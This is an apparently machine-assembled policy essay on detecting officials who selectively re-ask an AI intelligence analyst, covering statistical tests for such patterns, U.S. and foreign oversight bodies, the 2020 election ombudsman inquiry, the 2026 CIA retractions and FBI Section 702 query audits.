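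The agency's response to a flag matters as much as how many flags are wrong. Accusing everyone flagged in the first round would mean accusing 99 honest people, but if someone only looked at the attached documents and the stated reasons for re-asking, the mistakes would just waste some time.

### The reviewer's own repeated looks

A reviewer who runs enough tests can also find a pattern by chance. Suppose the reviewer divides the log into 50 subject areas and tests each at the 5% level. If every requester is honest and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated asking makes a requester more likely to get the answer they want for the same reason, and a reviewer who reports only the flagged area makes the same mistake.

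The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes the threshold 0.1% per area and brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. The lower threshold also makes real cases harder to find. If the office that used the top answer on six of eight questions were one of 50 the reviewer tested, its 0.12% would narrowly miss the threshold.

In *It Does Not Follow*, Simonsohn (2012) called Francis's critiques of individual papers "biased by cherry picking" and unfair to their targets. He objected that readers couldn't tell how many other papers Francis had examined first. Joachim Vandekerckhove disagreed in a mailing-list thread, arguing that each critique concerned one paper and made no claim about the field, so unpublished tests of other papers didn't affect it.

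Both points apply to an audit. Looking at 49 other offices doesn't change what one office did, so it doesn't change that office's likelihood ratio, but it does affect the prior. If the reviewer picked an office out of the whole agency, a 1% prior is reasonable, and a ratio of 38 gives a 28% probability that the office re-asked selectively. If the reviewer opened the log because of a credible complaint, the prior might be 20%, and the same ratio would give 90%. The complaint has to rest on something other than the repeated questions, or the reviewer would count the same evidence twice.

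Francis later answered the charge of cherry-picking in *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* (Francis, Tanzman and Matthews, 2014), which tested every psychology article from 2005 to 2012 that reported four or more studies in enough detail. It found too many successes in 15 of the 18 articles. An earlier survey of *Psychological Science* had found the same in 36 of 44, according to *Excess success for three related papers on racial bias*. When more than 80% of articles fail, singling out one author seems arbitrary, because the author may only have followed the customs of the field. Likewise, an agency that found selective re-asking in four-fifths of its offices would do better to change the rules for everyone than to name one office.

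In *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)*, Simonsohn argues that people who develop new statistical tools should anticipate misuse and build in safeguards. In a pattern audit, the reviewer could write down the subject areas, the grouping rule and the threshold before opening the log, then report how many tests they ran and how many offices passed.

Passing the test shouldn't clear an office, though. *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* (2025) warns that people sometimes use tools for exposing selection as proof that a body of research is fine. An office that re-asks selectively but has only a few questions on the log would usually pass, because the test would have too little data to detect the pattern.

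### Checking the log as it grows

An audit that waits for 30 answers may come too late to stop a bad briefing. But a reviewer who runs an ordinary 5% test every week, and stops as soon as it comes out positive, will eventually flag almost anyone. The statistician Abraham Wald addressed this problem in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), which describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. The investigator chooses the acceptable risks of a false positive and a false negative.

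The reviewer updates the likelihood ratio after every decision in the log. With a 5% risk of flagging a neutral office and a 20% risk of clearing a selective one, the limits are

- flag the office when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16;
- clear it when the ratio falls to 0.20/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21;
- otherwise wait for the next answer.

Three re-asks in a row after unwelcome answers give a ratio of 19, which is enough to flag the office. If the office instead accepts its first two unwelcome answers, the ratio falls to 0.08 and the reviewer clears the office. A neutral office has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever being flagged, however often the reviewer checks. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

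Three re-asks are very little evidence for flagging anyone. If an honest office asks again half the time after bad news, and its first three answers are all unwelcome, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the limit with them. With the stricter 0.1% risk, the upper limit becomes 800 and the office would need seven such re-asks in a row to reach it. The guarantee also holds only if the model of a neutral requester is right.

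Hospitals already use tests of this kind. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied Wald's method retrospectively to data on the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many people in his care. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports that an automated version, tried on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, raised six alerts in 83 hospital-years, compared with five in the state's own public reports.

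Wald's test ends with a decision, so it doesn't suit a continuous audit. An office with a long honest record would also build up a very low ratio, and could then re-ask selectively for months before anyone noticed. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the logarithms of the ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a long honest record doesn't offset later selective re-asking. But any chart left running long enough will give a false alarm, so its designers have to state the false-alarm rate per year.

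Imperial College London has run a system like this for English hospitals since 2007. The system, described in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018), monitors death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. The team set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% a year for each combination of trust and diagnosis or procedure, because too many false alarms would destroy confidence in the system. That allows up to 17 false alarms a year (135 × 122 × 0.001). Over about three years the system produced 255 alerts, of which perhaps 49 were due to chance. Staff review every alert before it goes out, and withhold it if the expected number of deaths is under five or if the hospital has recently had the same warning.

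An intelligence agency could copy the practice of announcing how many false alarms it expects. It should also be careful about crediting its alerts with any improvement that follows. Deaths at the flagged hospitals fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but the death rate began to fall immediately, and the warning letter takes about three months to arrive. Cecil and colleagues think some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Some hospitals may also have spotted the problem themselves. An office flagged in its worst quarter will probably re-ask less in the next one even if the reviewer never contacts it.

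### Who decides which answer was unwelcome?

All of these tests need someone to label each answer as welcome or unwelcome, and changing a few labels can change the result a lot. In the log of 30 answers, suppose the office asked again after an answer of "roughly even odds", and the reviewer labeled that answer unwelcome. If it was actually welcome, the ratio for that re-ask drops from 2.67 to 0.33, which divides the total by eight. Three such corrections reduce 15,000 to about 29. If we assume that honest offices re-ask half the time after bad news, two corrections reduce 38 to less than 2.

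The worst mistake would be to infer the label from what the office did next, marking an answer as unwelcome because the office asked again or as welcome because it stopped. Relabelling the log this way makes all 16 re-asks follow unwelcome answers and all 14 stops follow welcome ones, which raises the ratio from 15,000 to over 200 million without any new evidence.

Francis faced a milder version of this problem. *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (2014) summarises the statistician Valen Johnson's criticism that the person applying the test has to know the research question and choose which of an article's results bear on it. Johnson thought those choices left a great deal of freedom in one of Francis's analyses. An intelligence reviewer has the same freedom when an answer supports part of a policy and undermines the rest. For example, coders could reasonably disagree about whether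 a policy office would have welcomed the National Intelligence Council's mixed April 2025 memorandum on Venezuela.

Two coders should work separately, as with the grouping, and label the answers in shuffled order without seeing what the office did next. They should have a written statement of the policy as it stood when each answer arrived. Trump's proclamation about Tren de Aragua came 17 days after the council's first assessment, so a coder who used the proclamation to label that assessment would be relying on hindsight. The coders also need an "unclear" label. The reviewer should leave out the answers with that label, then check whether counting them either way changes the result.

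A policy statement still may not describe what the requester wanted. Some officials disagree with the policy they work on, and some analysts slant their findings against it. If an office wanted to discredit the president's position, using that position to code answers as welcome or unwelcome would reverse every label. An office that re-asked only after answers it disliked would then appear to re-ask only after answers it liked. The reviewer can test for re-asking in both directions, but that doubles the number of tests and requires a stricter threshold for each.

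## Who should read the logs, and how independent are they?

A reviewer of the logs has to choose which offices to examine, which requests belong together and which answers each office would have welcomed. A reviewer who depends on one of those offices for a job or a budget can make every choice in its favour without falsifying anything. The evidence on who could do the work better comes from statutes, an ombudsman's report on the 2020 election, press accounts of a survey of CIA staff, and a disputed 2026 review of finished CIA reports, none of which involved a log of AI runs.

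### A duty to watch for changes

The CIA already has an official whose duties come close to a pattern audit. It had an ombudsman at the time of the Iraq war, the one who spoke of "hammering" on analysts, and in December 2020 Congress wrote an Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity into law. Under the U.S. Code, the CIA's director appoints the ombudsman from the agency's current or former senior staff officers, and the ombudsman must survey the staff every year about analytic objectivity.

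Any CIA officer or employee can complain to the ombudsman about politicization, bias or poor tradecraft. The ombudsman must then investigate, decide whether the incident involved politicization, bias or a lack of objectivity, and write a report that recommends a remedy. Even without a complaint, the same section of the U.S. Code requires the ombudsman to "continuously monitor changes" in areas of analysis with a heightened risk of politicization. This monitoring is meant to ensure that any change in the analytic line, meaning the agency's standing judgment on a subject, comes from sound tradecraft.

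As in a pattern audit, the ombudsman reviews a series of judgments and can begin before anyone makes an accusation. If the CIA's judgment on a foreign gang moved from "unlikely" in February to "likely" in April, the ombudsman could ask what evidence had arrived in between. An analyst could answer by pointing to a new report, and nobody would have to discuss motives.

But selective re-asking needn't change the agency's position. In the gang example, the CIA could have kept its published judgment at 20% all week while the office quoted 60% in its own paper, and an ombudsman who watched only published judgments would have noticed nothing. The statute doesn't mention requesters or AI systems, and it gives the ombudsman no right to any particular record. But it leaves the methods of monitoring open, so an ombudsman who wanted to read AI logs could probably start without a new law if the director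 agreed.

Congress would learn little about such monitoring from the reports it now receives. Every quarter the ombudsman sends the House and Senate intelligence committees a list of the areas being monitored and a brief description of the methods, but doesn't have to tell them what the monitoring found. A separate annual report covers complaints and how the agency resolved them, so a suspicious pattern that nobody complained about could stay inside the CIA. A few more figures in the quarterly report would help, such as the number of question groups examined, the number with undisclosed repeats, and the largest shift between a first answer and the one an office used.

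### The ombudsman for all the agencies

Another ombudsman works for the director of national intelligence. Section 1020 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, required the director to name someone in the director's office who can counsel the office's analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into real or perceived politicization. The section does not set a term of office, grant a right to records or protect the ombudsman from dismissal. It mentions only the director's analysts, although complaints from other agencies have reached the ombudsman through those agencies' ombudsmen.

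Section 1019 of the same act provides for a kind of aggregate review. Each year, a person or unit chosen by the director picks topics and examines the finished intelligence on them. In December 2025, Congress amended this part of the U.S. Code to add an annual survey of objectivity across all the agencies, but ended the yearly briefings on the topic reviews. Until December 2027, the director must still report each year on complaints to ombudsmen and list the products concerned.

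Reviewers who read only finished products can miss a great deal, as an inquiry into the 2020 election showed.

### The 2020 election inquiry

Barry Zulauf was the ombudsman in the director's office when ombudsmen at three agencies brought him complaints about analysis of Russian and Chinese threats to the election. The Senate Intelligence Committee then asked for a review, and he sent the committee a report (ODNI, 2021) on 6 January 2021.

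The review's two parts gave opposite results. ODNI's standards staff applied their usual check against the tradecraft standards to election products from January to October 2020 and found no evidence of politicization. Zulauf held interviews and read emails about how the products came to be written, and found several attempts to politicize intelligence.

In one case, analysts from several agencies thought the first drafts of a memo published in May 2020 reflected their general agreement, but after review at the National Intelligence Council, the memo opened with what the agencies did not know. Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, then held it for weeks, and according to Zulauf it "underwent what appears to be politically motivated editing". In August, the council reused language from a threat assessment drafted early in the year, although the agencies had since published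 more current judgments. The older language was technically accurate, so someone who checked only the finished text would have had little reason to object.

The answer an office uses from an AI analyst is like the finished product, and the runs it discarded are like the drafts. Zulauf's results are therefore a reason to keep the discarded runs. But those results come from one inquiry, and leniency among the standards staff may explain part of the difference.

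Zulauf also came close to reviewing a pattern without ruling on motive. He wrote of wilful acts that had the effect of politicizing intelligence "whatever their motivations". The official who wrote the memo's new opening told him it was good tradecraft to set out what the agencies didn't know, and no ODNI official reported hearing anyone justify an edit in explicitly political terms. Yet the report names Grenell and his successor, John Ratcliffe, and identifies others by title. Leaving out the names would have concealed little, because so few people could hold up a memo of that kind. A pattern audit of a small, senior office would have the same difficulty concealing who was involved.

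Pressure came from analysts and their managers as well as from political appointees. Some China analysts seemed reluctant to have their work brought forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. CIA managers pressed officers on loan to the National Intelligence Council to withdraw support for a memo that gave an alternative view of China's activities. An audit that covered only policy offices would miss this behaviour, so it would also need to include the runs that analysts and managers start themselves.

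The ombudsman, Zulauf, did not interview Grenell or his departed staff because they were no longer within his remit. He also found no one who admitted writing a set of talking points from March 2020 that differed in substance from the agencies' views. A log with names and times might have identified the author, but Zulauf would still have needed a way to make a former official answer questions. His report did not reach the Senate until two months after the election.

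The report's publication depended on the character of two people. Zulauf later recalled telling Ratcliffe, his superior, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law. He said he had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe maintained that he was right about China, but he let the report go out unchanged and accepted its recommendations. Section 1020 would not have stopped a less tolerant director from replacing the ombudsman before the report came out. Ratcliffe is now the CIA's director and has the power to appoint that agency's ombudsman.

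### What a survey can add

A log would show that an analyst reran a question four times but not that the analyst was afraid of the answer, which an anonymous survey might reveal. In July 2026, Shane Harris described the CIA ombudsman's annual survey in *The Atlantic*. In passages quoted by the politics blog Outside the Beltway, he reports that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Donald Trump returned to office. Harris relied on several people familiar with the results, which were not public. The survey is voluntary, and it was unclear how many of the thousands of eligible employees had answered.

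Many of the complaints concerned people outside the CIA. Al Jazeera's *Concern inside the CIA over the politicization of intelligence reports under Trump*, an Arabic summary of Harris's article, reports that many respondents criticised Tulsi Gabbard's decisions as director of national intelligence, including the dismissals over Tren de Aragua. Most were content with their immediate managers and thought they still protected independent analysis. The CIA replied that it was committed to giving policymakers independent analysis and pointed to recent successful operations.

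These answers can't show whether anyone changed an assessment. Worried employees may be more likely to fill in a voluntary survey, and a CIA analyst can be alarmed by dismissals at another office without changing any assessments. The ombudsman also has to decide which areas of analysis carry the most risk, and survey answers could help with that. If analysts who work on Iran reported much more pressure than those who work on Africa, the ombudsman could check whether they also reran more questions. The survey would have to ask what each person works on, which might be enough to identify someone in a team of four.

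### The retractions of February 2026

The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel drawn from outside the intelligence agencies, carried out a different kind of aggregate review. According to the CIA, the board examined hundreds of finished CIA reports from the previous decade and judged 19 substandard, and the agency's own review, led by deputy director Michael Ellis, agreed. The agency retracted 17 and withdrew two for revision (The Independent, *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*).

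The CIA said it acted because the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. It published three of them with redactions. A 2021 report was about women who recruit for violent white extremist movements. According to PJ Media's *Biased Spies* (2026), a senior CIA official said this report waded into foreign debates about gender roles and did not discuss actual threats of political violence. The official objected to a 2020 report on contraceptive shortages because it relied on sources such as Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and campaigns for access to it. The third, from 2015, was about LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. The official also said that career officers had reviewed the board's choices before the agency acted.

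Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the three published reports and disagreed. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he writes that the reports make clear judgments, cite their reporting and don't recommend policy. He doesn't accept a politically sensitive subject as evidence of bias, because analysts follow the questions policymakers ask. A senior official had dismissed the reports as being about diversity, equity and inclusion. Byman, in *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, objects that they cover human rights crackdowns, threats to economic development and recruitment by violent extremists. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a statement from his office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), that political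 appointees had made a judgment that belongs to intelligence professionals.

The public can read only three of the 19, so it can't settle the argument about all of them. A report can cite its sources correctly and still rely too heavily on advocacy groups. Zulauf had also found analysts whose dislike of a policy seemed to affect their work, so the board had some reason to look for bias.

The selection of reports is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions from the review. The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026), which is plainly sympathetic to the retractions, says the board examined 300 reports but that it is unclear how they were chosen. The board rejected 19 of them, or about 6%. If the board drew the 300 at random, it would probably have rejected between 4% and 10% of all CIA reports. If it searched for reports on gender, race and sexuality, the 6%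 would not be evidence about the rest of the agency's work.

The three published reports all concern subjects on which American conservatives often accuse officials of bias, and Curlee describes the 19 in similar terms. A board that looked only for that kind of bias would miss other kinds, even if all its findings were correct. The remaining mistakes could then be biased in the opposite direction, as they were in the example of the 100 questions.

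Trump chose the board's members and can dismiss them at will. They include the former Republican congressman Devin Nunes and Katie Miller, whose husband Stephen had asked for the assessment of Tren de Aragua, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). IBTimes UK's *CIA Bias* also lists Brad Wenstrup, another former Republican congressman, and Reince Priebus, a former chair of the Republican National Committee. Ellis then reviewed the board's list, but Ellis serves the same president. This doesn't prove that the board judged any report wrongly, but it gives people who distrust the president no reason to trust the result, and an audit needs their trust to settle disputes about politicization.

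A similar board auditing an AI analyst's logs might report truthfully that human analysts had rerun questions until the answers embarrassed the White House, but never check the White House's own requests. Readers of its findings couldn't tell what it had left out. Any reviewer could guard against suspicion of selective auditing by auditing every office or choosing offices at random, and by publishing separate counts for each side of a disputed policy.

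The retractions also suggest that aggregate review may threaten analysts even without accusing them individually. The CIA did not publicly accuse any analyst by name, but O'Neill still expects analysts to learn which judgments bring punishment, and to hedge or avoid those subjects. They could learn this because the board and the CIA ruled on the content of the reports. A pattern audit would be less threatening if the reviewer examined only how an office chose among its answers and left others to decide whether the chosen answer was right.

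### Protecting the reviewer from dismissal

Curlee calls the ombudsman in the director's office "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", because complaints go up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. She proposes that Congress give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and a direct reporting line to the oversight committees, and require written notice before the ombudsman can be removed. Under her proposal, directors could still overrule their analysts, but any recall or substantive revision of a report would require a written rationale, which would go to the committees with the dissents preserved.

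Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside the government. Under the U.S. Code (2019), the inspector general for the intelligence agencies reports to the director of national intelligence and works under the director's general supervision. Only the president can remove this inspector general, and the president must send the intelligence committees written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. The inspector general has direct access to relevant records and can subpoena documents from outside the government. The director can halt an investigation to protect vital national security interests but must tell the committees. The CIA has its own inspector general, whose purposes under the U.S. Code include keeping the agency's director informed about problems in its programmes.

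These offices would have a much stronger claim to see an AI log than either ombudsman has now. Their staff are used to securing records and tracing who did what, but have less practice judging whether two questions about a foreign government mean the same thing.

Advance notice slows a dismissal but doesn't prevent it. In April 2020, Trump told the committees he was removing Michael Atkinson and immediately put him on leave. Atkinson was the inspector general who had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint behind Trump's first impeachment. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in other departments without the notice the law required. A federal judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not order reinstatement.

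Curlee also doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. Notice would still help a pattern audit, because the committees would have 30 days to demand a copy of the logs. But her proposal concerns complaints and recalls, so Congress would have to add a right to read every logged run. Without that right, even a well-protected ombudsman might have no logs to read.

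### Congress as the reviewer

The president doesn't appoint members of Congress, and congressional committees can subpoena former officials, whom Zulauf couldn't question. But the majority party usually decides when to issue subpoenas, and it has little incentive to embarrass a president of its own party. Reuters' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026) reports that the Republican-run Congress did little to scrutinise the intelligence agencies in the first two years of Trump's second term.

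That is due to change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning the midterm elections of 3 November. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, told Reuters he would investigate firings he considers retaliatory. Democrats also want to know whether analysts have censored themselves. Himes said he had read a legally required survey in which staff reported that they began to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. He did not explain how the investigations would proceed.

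Himes already has a conclusion in mind. He promises to "tell the story of the patriots who were fired", which is normal for an opposition politician but a poor way to start an audit. If his staff chose the question groups and decided which answers the White House would have welcomed, Republicans could object to the labels just as Democrats object to the advisory board's list. The parties could avoid some of these objections by agreeing on the rules before anyone opens the logs.

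The administration may also refuse to hand over records. Before the elections, the Associated Press article *House Democrats plan vast oversight of Trump administration. Impeachment is an option* reported that Democrats expected the administration might ignore subpoenas. The conflict has since sharpened, according to Ward and Cheney's *How the White House plans to put Democrats on defense on oversight*. The White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, that some planned investigations could be criminal. A White House spokesperson denied that this was a threat, and the attorney general said there were no active criminal investigations of incoming members over their comments about oversight. In August, the Justice Department also issued an opinion extending executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential,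 to conversations with advisers outside the government.

### Reviewers with direct access

Some countries give an outside body access to their intelligence agencies' systems. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the agencies to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, any documents and system access needed for an investigation. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years. Removing the commissioner sooner requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

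Staff of the Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, can search the intelligence services' systems themselves, and so can Norway's EOS Committee, whose members are elected by parliament. Reviewers with this access don't have to ask an agency for the right file, so the agency has less chance to guess what they are looking for. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a legal right to almost all information held by government departments, apart from Cabinet confidences.

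| Reviewer | Access to records | Power to compel | Who can remove the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA ombudsman | No right in the statute | None in the statute | The statute is silent; the CIA's director appoints |
| Ombudsman in the director of national intelligence's office | No right in the statute | None in the statute | The statute is silent; the director appoints |
| President's Intelligence Advisory Board | What agencies provide on the president's orders | Only through the president | The president, at will |
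| US intelligence community inspector general | Direct, within the office's remit | Can subpoena documents from outside the government | The president, with reasons and 30 days' notice |
| Congressional intelligence committees | What agencies provide or a subpoena obtains | Subpoena, normally with the majority's support | The chamber and its leaders, or voters |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Any documents or systems an investigation needs | Agencies have a legal duty to assist | Normally only with a vote of both Houses of Parliament |
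| Dutch CTIVD | Direct search of the services' systems | Staff of the services must cooperate | The government, on grounds set by law |
| Norwegian EOS Committee | Direct search of the services' systems | Can summon people to give evidence | Parliament, which elects the members |
| Canadian review agency | Almost all records, except Cabinet confidences | Right to documents and explanations | The government, for cause |

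Better access doesn't mean that these bodies already audit patterns of requests. The British, Dutch and Norwegian reviewers mainly check whether agencies stay within the law, for example when they intercept communications, and an official who asks an AI analyst the same question five times usually breaks no law. The Canadian agency's remit fits better because it can consider whether a department used its powers reasonably, and it can follow a question from an intelligence agency into the department that asked it. Even so, if ministers discussed the gang paper in Cabinet, the agency might see all five runs but not the paper.

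### Reading the paper as well as the log

As the Canadian exception suggests, the log and the paper that used the answer may belong to different institutions. If the office in the gang example were part of the White House, the CIA's ombudsman could find the five runs on a CIA server but would have no right to see the briefing paper. The advisory board might see both, but it serves the president. A congressional committee might get the log from the CIA, but the White House might then claim executive privilege over the paper.

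Dividing oversight of the log among several groups would help. An inspector general could hold a sealed copy, so that neither the requesters nor the ombudsman's superiors could quietly delete a run. The ombudsman, who knows the tradecraft, could group the requests and review them under pseudonyms. Members of both parties on the intelligence committees would receive the counts at the same time and could ask the inspector general to check a random sample of groups. The drawbacks are that more people would have access to very sensitive questions and a spy would have another copy to steal.

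Even with this division, no one reading the logs would have the White House paper. Attaching the run count to every answer before it leaves the CIA would at least show the number to the office's staff, though they could still leave it out of the paper.

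## What have earlier audits of intelligence queries achieved, and whom did they expose?

The American government has long kept logs of two kinds of intelligence request that don't involve AI. Justice Department lawyers audit the FBI's searches of intercepted messages. Intelligence agencies also record "unmasking" requests, in which an official asks for the name of an American left anonymous in a report. The search audits led to large changes in rules and software, but almost nobody was publicly named. The unmasking records led to public accusations against named officials, which a federal prosecutor later did not support. The evidence comes from official reports, court opinions and the press.

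### How reviewers check the FBI's searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the collection also includes Americans' messages. FBI staff can search their share of it by name, phone number or email address. A search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting it will find some, and avoid retrieving much else.

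For each search about an American, the FBI logs the search term, the date, the user and a written statement of the facts that justify the search, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's inspector general. Since 2024 the user has also had to enter the name of the person who approved the search, in practice nearly always an FBI lawyer.

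Every week the FBI sends its search logs to lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division. They can't open the FBI's search systems themselves, so they email the user or the user's office when an entry is unclear. In the year from April 2024, they reviewed every search that users had labelled as being about an American, roughly 9,089. They sampled the other searches, reading 498 drawn at random from across the bureau and another 10,667 from 18 field offices and one headquarters division.

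The samples served as a check on the labels, which users choose themselves. The lawyers found 66 searches about Americans that users had labelled as something else, 37 of them by one person working from outdated guidance. An intelligence agency would need a similar check if it let requesters declare which of their runs belong to the same question.

Unlike a pattern audit, these reviews come close to judging the intent of each request, because the lawyers rule on each search separately and its purpose is part of the legal test. But the lawyers also look for causes that many bad searches share, as a pattern audit would.

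### What the audits found

From about 2016, the lawyers found a growing number of improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which a user ran a long list of names under a single justification. In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, violated the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The court also criticised the FBI for not recording why it searched for Americans, since the CIA and two other agencies already recorded their reasons.

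In 2019 the FBI responded by giving users a menu of ready-made reasons and a box for writing their own. The lawyers kept finding violations, including one batch job that covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and another that covered people arrested around the protests of summer 2020. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and questioned whether picking a reason from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. The FBI then required users to type the facts themselves. A form that asks officials why they are repeating a question to an AI analyst should probably also require them to type the facts.

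The inspector general's report and Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* supply the figures below.

| Year to November | Published count of FBI searches about Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Not given on the same basis | The FBI creates an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 9.4% | Systems leave out section 702 data unless the user opts in; lawyers approve large batch jobs; users type their own reasons |
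| 2022 | 119,383 | About 3.1% | The deputy director approves searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not given | Penalties for careless searches; lawyers approve all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1%, in the year from April 2024 | Advance approval and an audit for every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not given | The FBI switches off an unlogged search tool |

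The 2021 peak came mostly from large batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers, so it exaggerates the later fall. The totals also depend on the counting method. Just Security gives about 200,000 searches for 2022 under an older method, whereas the inspector general's table gives 119,383.

By the last year of the review, most remaining mistakes were clerical. Of the 9,089 searches, 127 broke a rule, and 68 of those failed the legal test. In 37 of the 68, users had mistyped the search term. In most of another 13, they had left off a filter that would have narrowed the search. In the other 18, or 0.2% of all searches, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

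### Auditing compared with rules and software

The FBI adopted so many reforms within a few years that the Justice Department OIG did not try to measure how much each contributed, but the order of events gives some idea.

Auditing alone did not stop the bad searches. The problems were at their worst between 2016 and 2021, when the lawyers were already reviewing searches. Their reviews did show that many of the bad searches happened because users did not know they were searching section 702 data, which the software included unless they opted out. After the FBI reversed that default in mid-2021, the court noted a "precipitous decline" in searches and said the new default was the only apparent explanation.

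The FBI's internal audits came closest to a before-and-after comparison. In a sample of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021, 82% met the legal standard. In a second sample of 558, taken after the new default and the approval rule for large batch jobs, 96% did. According to the Justice Department's lawyers, the auditors also understood the standard better the second time, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in how they assessed searches. The improvement still came before the FBI introduced special penalties for careless searchers in June 2023.

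The effect of auditing every search is harder to isolate because the audits became mandatory in April 2024, at the same time as advance approval for each search about an American. The audits could have prevented mistakes by making users careful, and the approvals could have done so by stopping bad searches before they ran. The lawyers give the approvals part of the credit.

Audits therefore seem to have mainly identified problems, while software and approval rules did much of the work of fixing them. This is encouraging for pattern audits, because reversing a default requires no finding about any one person. But the new default mainly prevented accidents, and an official who keeps asking an AI analyst the same question to get a particular conclusion is doing so deliberately.

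### Searches that escaped the log

In August 2024, the Justice Department's lawyers learned of a tool that let FBI staff pick a person from a list of those in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. The lawyers concluded that each use was a search. The FBI had not treated these uses as searches, so its system had not recorded them or required staff to give a reason or get approval. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025 and later restored it with logging.

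Just Security argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown, and so is the true compliance rate. That is correct, but searches may still have fallen. The lawyers thought that if the original search met the legal test, most of the unlogged searches probably would have too, because the tool only narrowed the original results. Nobody can check this because the data don't exist.

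No one could have found this gap from the logs, because the missing searches left no entries. The lawyers sometimes find such functions by watching FBI staff use the system. A reviewer of an AI analyst should likewise sit with users and try every button, because a command such as "shorten this" or "make it more direct" could produce a new answer without counting as a run.

The FBI also keeps no record of requests that its deputy director turns down. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists, but the bureau could not provide examples. The inspector general recommended recording all such requests. The FBI objected that this would take resources without further protecting anyone's privacy. Refused requests to an AI analyst are worth recording because the requester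 may try again in milder words.

The published totals would not reveal selective re-asking because, as The Record explains, the FBI counts a search once even if someone runs it many times. The Record also quotes an innocent reason for repeating a search, that new messages may have arrived since the last one. Removing duplicates makes sense for a statistic about Americans' privacy, but an audit for re-asking has to count every run.

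### The law in 2026

Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported the latest increase, citing an FBI letter to Congress, though the figures work out to a 34% increase. ODNI called the same change a slight increase when it released its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), put compliance at 98.9% for the searches about Americans that the FBI had identified and lawyers had reviewed.

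Congress struggled to renew the law. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the House passed a bill in April that would have required that ODNI receive a written justification for every search and punished intentional misuse with up to five years in prison. The Senate rejected it over an unrelated provision, and Congress settled for a 45-day extension. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the authority lapsed on 12 June after the House voted down another extension by 218 votes to 198, but argues that the programme had not shut down. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that the practical effect of a lapse was debated.

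The duty to audit every search about an American had its own expiry date, 20 April 2026. The inspector general had urged the lawyers to keep auditing after that date. The FBI's internal audit office was already weaker by then. It had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head had resigned in 2025 after the bureau decided to move the office into the Inspection Division, which also investigates misconduct. The inspector general could not yet tell whether the move would make the office less effective, but it might make staff more nervous about answering auditors' questions.

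### Unmasking

American intelligence reports usually replace the names of Americans with a phrase such as "U.S. person 1". An authorised reader who needs the name to understand the report can ask the agency for it. The agency records who asked and decides whether to reveal the name. According to ODNI's annual reports, the National Security Agency revealed about 9,500 identities in 2017, 16,700 in 2018 and 10,000 in 2019. These totals show that the practice is routine, but not whether any request was improper.

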